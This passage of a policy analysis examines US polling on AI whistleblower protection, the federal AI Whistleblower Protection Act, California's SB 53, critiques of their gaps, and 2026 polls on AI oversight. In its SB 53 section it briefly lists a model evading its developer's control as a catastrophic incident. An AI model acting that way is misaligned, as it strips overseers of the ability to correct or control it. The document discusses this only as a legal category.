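| Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% | 32 points |
| The whole bill | 59% | 20% | 22% | 27 points |

Support for the bill's individual provisions ranged from 53% to 74%. Respondents liked measures that would directly prevent a disaster and were less sure about new institutions and duties whose purpose needed explaining. A whistleblower clause might have done as well as emergency shutdown if AIPI had described it as a way to learn of dangers in time, but it might have left a third of respondents unsure if described as a new set of legal rights for employees and contractors.

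In its early August poll, AIPI found that 65% of voters supported the bill and 69% supported broad whistleblower protection. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 34% of voters, or about half of the bill's supporters, must have wanted both. The true share is surely higher, since people who want strict rules for AI companies probably tend to favour both.

Readers can learn even less from the published totals about the bill's opponents, who made up 25% of the sample. Anywhere from none to all of them could have wanted broad protection. None did if that support came entirely from the 65% of respondents who backed the bill and another 4% who had no opinion on it. A crosstab of the whistleblower answers by support for the bill would show which is closer to the truth, and AIPI already has the data to produce it.

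Among people who followed the bill closely, opinions on the whistleblower clause did not always match opinions on the bill. Anthropic leaned towards the bill but thought its whistleblower protections were too broad. Ball opposed the bill, but after Newsom's veto he proposed breaking it "into smaller, more manageable pieces", including whistleblower protection for employees at the leading AI labs. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* quotes the passage. Ball raised whistleblower protection as a question and did not endorse any particular text, but he expected that a serious effort on that issue alone would produce something sensible.

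## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the polls since 2025

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left AI employees who report dangers that break no law with no more protection than they had when the right-to-warn signatories complained. Members of Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. No known poll from 2025 or 2026 asks voters about AI whistleblowers, so advocates of the federal bill cite a 2020 poll about fraud. The other available evidence of voters' views is the 2024 polling and newer polls on AI regulation.

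### What the federal bill would protect

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who had demanded OpenAI's contracts in 2024, introduced S. 1792 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsor the House companion bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (H.R. 3460).

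The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

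The Act would protect workers who report a concern they reasonably believe, even if they turn out to be wrong. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members of Congress and managers with power to act, but not to journalists or the public.

The Act would considerably strengthen protection for the safety tester whose company lawfully releases a model that helps people make biological weapons. Releasing the model despite the test report looks like a failure to respond to a specific danger, and the Act covers reports to the federal agency that received the results, so the company could no longer dismiss the tester for reporting to it.

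The bill also covers workers far beyond AI companies. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes its beneficiaries as people who work for AI companies, but the text defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays the worker. A nurse who warns a regulator that her hospital keeps using triage software that misses heart attacks would seem to qualify. The bill excludes only common products that contain some AI, such as word processors. Pollsters in 2024 asked only about AI companies, so even their most favorable results don't measure support for protecting workers like the nurse.

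A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court, before a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill uses the rules of proof from a law that protects aviation workers. The worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees.

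Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before going to court, and the aviation rules that govern those complaints allow only 90 days. The bill allows up to six years to bring a court case, which The Legal 500 contrasts with a three-year period for federal employees. Unless a court reads the bill differently, a worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer before filing a complaint could lose the claim.

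### Gaps in the text

The most detailed critique of the bill comes from supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) wrote *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably after amending it.

They object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal employees protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer responded. Under the AI bill, a company could point to any measure it had taken, however weak, and argue that it had responded. If the tester's managers had added a filter that blocked some questions about pathogens, the company would say that the tester had nothing to report.

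Gitau and colleagues probably exaggerate when they call this a double burden of proof, because the reasonable-belief standard applies to the company's response as well as to the danger. They do not discuss a worse consequence of the wording. When the tester first tells a manager about the test results, nobody has yet failed to respond, so the bill, read literally, protects the second warning but not the first. A court might well refuse to read it that way.

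The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, and an employer could also argue that handing over trade secrets was not lawful. The existing immunity for trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill lets the tester report a danger the company has not addressed, but does not make it illegal to leave a danger unaddressed, so the immunity might not apply.

The bill provides that no contract, including a nondisclosure agreement, can waive the rights it creates. This would help a former employee who knows the law and is ready to rely on it, but Gitau and colleagues point out that most people bound by a broad agreement are not in that position and will keep quiet. They want Congress to copy the SEC rule that the OpenAI complainants invoked in 2024, which forbids companies from impeding reports, whether or not anyone has tried to make one.

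They also think some of the people best placed to see a danger would have no protection. AI developers often let outside organisations test a model before release, sometimes in an unpaid partnership. A researcher at such an organisation is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer, so she would be unprotected even if she discovered that the developer had hidden half of her results from a regulator. They would extend protection to anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

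The back-pay remedy is another weak point, because AI companies give employees so much of their pay in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. If it does not, doubling the cash portion of a year's pay yields roughly $480,000 to $620,000, so the supposedly punitive remedy would do little more than replace the engineer's lost pay.

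Foreign employees on work visas who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country. The bill does not mention immigration. The critique proposes letting workers who make a credible showing of retaliation stay and work while their complaints are pending.

Some of the other proposals are ambitious, such as fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation and prison for managers who deliberately retaliate. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, which would deter retaliation far better than one engineer's back pay but would also change the politics of the bill. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the bill places almost no burden on companies, since they can comply by not retaliating and need not test anything or delay a product. That is a strong argument for Republicans who dislike regulation, but each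 penalty Congress adds weakens it.

### SB 53 beside the federal bill

California's SB 53 took effect at the beginning of 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold SB 1047 used. Unlike SB 1047, it does not protect contractors. Its whistleblower section covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for these risks qualifies, but a marketing employee who sees the test report does not.

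Such an employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger qualifies only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

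If a chatbot gave teenagers dangerous dieting advice, an employee who told a federal agency that managers had ignored the problem would have a fair claim under the federal bill, because the danger is to public health and can be described specifically. The claim would fail under SB 53 because the harm, even if it reached thousands of teenagers, would not result from a single incident of a listed kind.

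SB 53 allows reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to managers or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill in one respect, because it forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent these reports. The ban protects only disclosures to the recipients listed above, not to the public, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says it covers agreements that stop employees from "speaking publicly".

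### What voters approved and what the texts contain

The federal bill and SB 53 only partly match what AIPI asked voters in June and August 2024.

| | AIPI's 2024 questions | Federal bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | June: an employee. August, broad option: employees and contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
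| To whom | June: the public. August: not specified | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
| About what | June: signs that the company is compromising safety. August, broad option: any safety concern | Violations of federal law, unanswered dangers, security lapses | Violations of SB 53, dangers from a catastrophic risk |
| Company secrets | August: 51% against redacting published safety plans, 25% in favour | No contract can waive the right to report | Companies may redact published plans; no contract can block a protected report |

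In AIPI's August question, 17% preferred the narrow option, which covered direct employees who report breaches of a company's safety protocol. California's SB 53 is close to that option, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a breach of the framework is a breach of the law. But SB 53 also covers reports of possible catastrophes, and it excludes employees who do not work on safety. The federal bill is closer to the broad option, which 69% preferred, because it includes contractors. However, its standard of a substantial and specific danger that managers have failed to address is stricter than the poll option's "any safety concern".

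SB 53 follows Anthropic's 2024 proposal on redaction by letting companies black out trade secrets and sensitive security details and requiring them to keep the full text for five years. A narrow majority in AIPI's August poll opposed this approach.

The federal bill's clause on security lapses has the clearest link to public opinion. A rule requiring AI labs to protect their most powerful models from theft was the most popular measure in AIPI's June 2024 poll, with 80% in favour and no party gap. The bill would protect an engineer who told the FBI that her company stores its newest model on a poorly protected server. AIPI never asked about whistleblowers like her, who would be helping to keep a company's secrets, but voters would probably find them the easiest to support.

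Both texts leave out disclosure to the public, the only kind that AIPI's June question described. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, open their case for a wider bill with Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI shares rather than sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. But the bill as introduced would probably not have helped him, because it protects people whose employers punish them for reporting to an official or a manager. Kokotajlo stood to lose his shares for refusing to sign, and he wanted to be free to warn the public.

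Gitau and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the article about Kokotajlo, propose a limited right to go public. An employee would first have to report through official channels and wait a reasonable time for action. These requirements would not apply if the danger were imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The right would never cover classified information. The proposal resembles the fourth commitment in the right-to-warn letter but has clearer conditions.

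They concede that a right to go straight to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That is too pessimistic, at least for federal employees, who can often report a danger to the press if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court protected an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to cut marshals from overnight flights. The bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protected him, but it covers AI workers' disclosures only to official recipients.

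It is hard to say how much this omission matters to voters. The engineer who posts her company's testing schedule on social media would have had protection under the proposal that 69% supported in June 2024. She would have none under the federal bill or SB 53, and probably none under the critique's amendment unless she had first complained to someone. But AIPI did not ask respondents to choose between leaks to the public and reports to an agency. Most people who would protect the engineer would presumably also protect a tester who writes to a regulator, so at least 69% would probably support the federal bill if a poll described it in one sentence without counterarguments. Lawmakers could reasonably read the poll as support for the bill, but it is not evidence that voters care about the missing protection for public disclosures.

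### Stalled in committee

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and the House sent H.R. 3460 to Education and Workforce. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, lists six endorsements of the bill from whistleblower and AI safety groups. Later in 2025, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 22 organisations wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Senate committee's Republican chair. They argued that insiders, not regulators, had usually been the first to warn about technology, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

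The committee did not act. The Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single objecting senator can stop it. The bill was still pending in early November.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 113 would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The same part of the draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the two then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.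 The rules for the most powerful systems went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose main requirements are publishing information, reporting incidents and submitting to outside audits. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

Whistleblower groups had already rejected this bargain. In a December 2025 coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but called it "in no way a fair exchange" for taking away the states' power to govern AI. They argued that whistleblowers need laws whose violations they can report. This argument applies less to the federal bill than they suggest, because the only legal violations S. 1792 covers are those of federal law, so losing state laws would not reduce what it covers. The danger clause would also remain. State whistleblower protection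 would be weakened more. According to Trahan's office, the package would replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules. If so, California employees could no longer report breaches of the replaced state rules.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and that incoming committee chairs were already promising to investigate AI companies. Democrats are the more supportive party in every poll on the subject, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley led and Hawley and Blackburn sponsored, could lose some of its appeal to Republicans if it becomes part of a Democratic campaign against the industry.

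### The 2020 poll in the 2026 campaign

The National Whistleblower Center (NWC), an advocacy group that helped Grassley draft the bill, uses public opinion as one of its main arguments. Smulison's newsletter article *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives three figures for likely voters: 81% wanted laws for employees who report corporate fraud to be a priority, 86% wanted stronger protection for federal whistleblowers, and 44% were more likely to vote for a candidate who agreed.

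These are the Marist results from September 2020. Smulison names the pollster and the sponsor but not the year, so a reader in 2026 could easily take them for recent figures, and perhaps for figures about AI, since the article is about an AI bill. He describes the questions accurately but leaves out that only a minority wanted Congress to act immediately.

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the NWC's board, was a contributing editor of the newspaper that commissioned the Marist poll. The campaign for the bill is citing a poll that its allies paid for and that covered a different subject, though this does not make the results wrong.

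The NWC's new survey asks members of Congress, rather than voters, to state a position on the AI bill and on whistleblower protection in general. A public tracker shows who has replied. Jeana Lee, who manages the programme, says that "policy action often lags behind public opinion", and the tracker should help supporters press members who have not answered. The survey will overstate support for the bill in Congress, since members who like it have good reason to reply and the rest can stay silent without penalty. Grassley's attempt at unanimous consent was a harder test of that support.

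The NWC has not published a poll in which voters are given a description of S. 1792 and an argument on each side, then asked whether Congress should pass it. If the NWC believes support for the bill is broad, it has little reason to avoid such a poll.

### Polls on AI oversight in 2026

Pollsters asked many questions about AI in 2026, mostly about what the government should make companies do. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closest to the whistleblower question, though its questions on AI regulation do not mention employees. The polling firm surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It recruits its panel partly by random sampling of addresses and phone numbers, which is better than relying on volunteers alone. In the survey, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems,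 and 11% were opposed. Another question found that 89% wanted an independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

The 89% figure concerns the same documents that the safety tester would have to leak. If Congress required companies to publish them, the tester would have much less to reveal, and a company that withheld them would be breaking federal law, which an employee could report under the bill's first category. The figure does not show that 89% would protect the tester under present law, because respondents were judging a duty on companies, they heard no argument against it, and the published answers include no option for people who were unsure. When AIPI gave Californians a choice about redacted safety plans in 2024, only about half favored full disclosure.

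Two other results in the Verasight survey are relevant to who should receive whistleblowers' reports. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say and 16% the company, while 35% were not sure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. More respondents chose the government than the company on both questions, though less than a majority each time. Under the federal bill, almost every external report goes to the government, but voters who trust neither side might prefer the independent organisation that the right-to-warn signatories asked for.

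In the same survey, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This suspicion of the industry should help an employee who accuses a company of carelessness, although people who distrust a company do not necessarily believe the person it has fired.

The best figures on the split between the parties come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. It polled about 1,300 people twice, in February and March and in June and July. Respondents chose between "too little", "about the right amount" and "too much", apparently in answer to a question about government regulation of AI.

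| Answered "too little" | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| Party gap | 24 points | 22 points |

The 5-point rise among Republicans could be chance, because the margin of error on a change between two samples of about 500 is at least 6 points. The party gap is real, and even after allowing for chance in both groups, it was unlikely to be much below 17 points in the summer. But only 9% of Republicans thought there was too much regulation, about the same as among Democrats. Most of the gap comes from Republicans who were content with the present amount.

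Other polls from the year had similar but less detailed results. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it very urgent. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and found that they preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute's *New Polling* reports almost the same result, 81% to 8%, in competitive House districts.

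The figures for Republicans vary widely with the question. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by a consumer advocacy group, cites a poll in which 75% of Republicans said the government should do more to regulate AI, 17 points above Annenberg's summer figure. Offering a middle answer draws away people who would otherwise agree that the government should do more, and an advocacy group has no reason to include polls that offer one in its memo.

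Lau and colleagues cite a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on AI safety or on employees who report dangers.

### From oversight to whistleblowers

The 68% and the 78% are imperfect substitutes for the missing whistleblower poll. People who want stricter rules for AI companies probably tend to want protection for employees who expose them, but a person can hold either opinion without the other. A voter who wants a regulator to inspect every model may think that leaks are a poor replacement for inspectors, while someone who dislikes regulators may like whistleblower protection for the reason LawAI gives, that it leaves companies free to release what they want. Gitau and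 colleagues similarly present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation.

The second kind of voter may be common among Republicans. In AIPI's June 2024 poll, Republicans were more favourable to the ban on retaliation than to rules on AI misinformation or political ads. The samples were too small to be conclusive, but the pattern makes it doubtful that a question on whistleblowers would show the 22-point gap Annenberg found on regulation. The bill's sponsors, three senators from each party, fit the same pattern.

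The oversight polls also cannot show how voters would react to a particular employee who speaks out. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation. No poll is known to cover her case or that of any other AI employee who spoke out in 2026.

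Her case tests opinion better than the simpler ones in poll questions because its facts are in dispute. AIPI told respondents the company's motive by using the word "retaliate", but in real cases the two sides usually disagree about the motive. The federal bill addresses this through its rules on proof. If her objections counted as a protected report, she would have to show that they contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would also have the law presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise, as California already does under another employment law.

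Voters might find that presumption fair to an employee who has little access to the company's records. They might also worry that an employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to protect herself. The 2024 polls did not ask about either possibility, and a voter's agreement that companies should not punish whistleblowers does not show who that voter thinks should have to prove retaliation.
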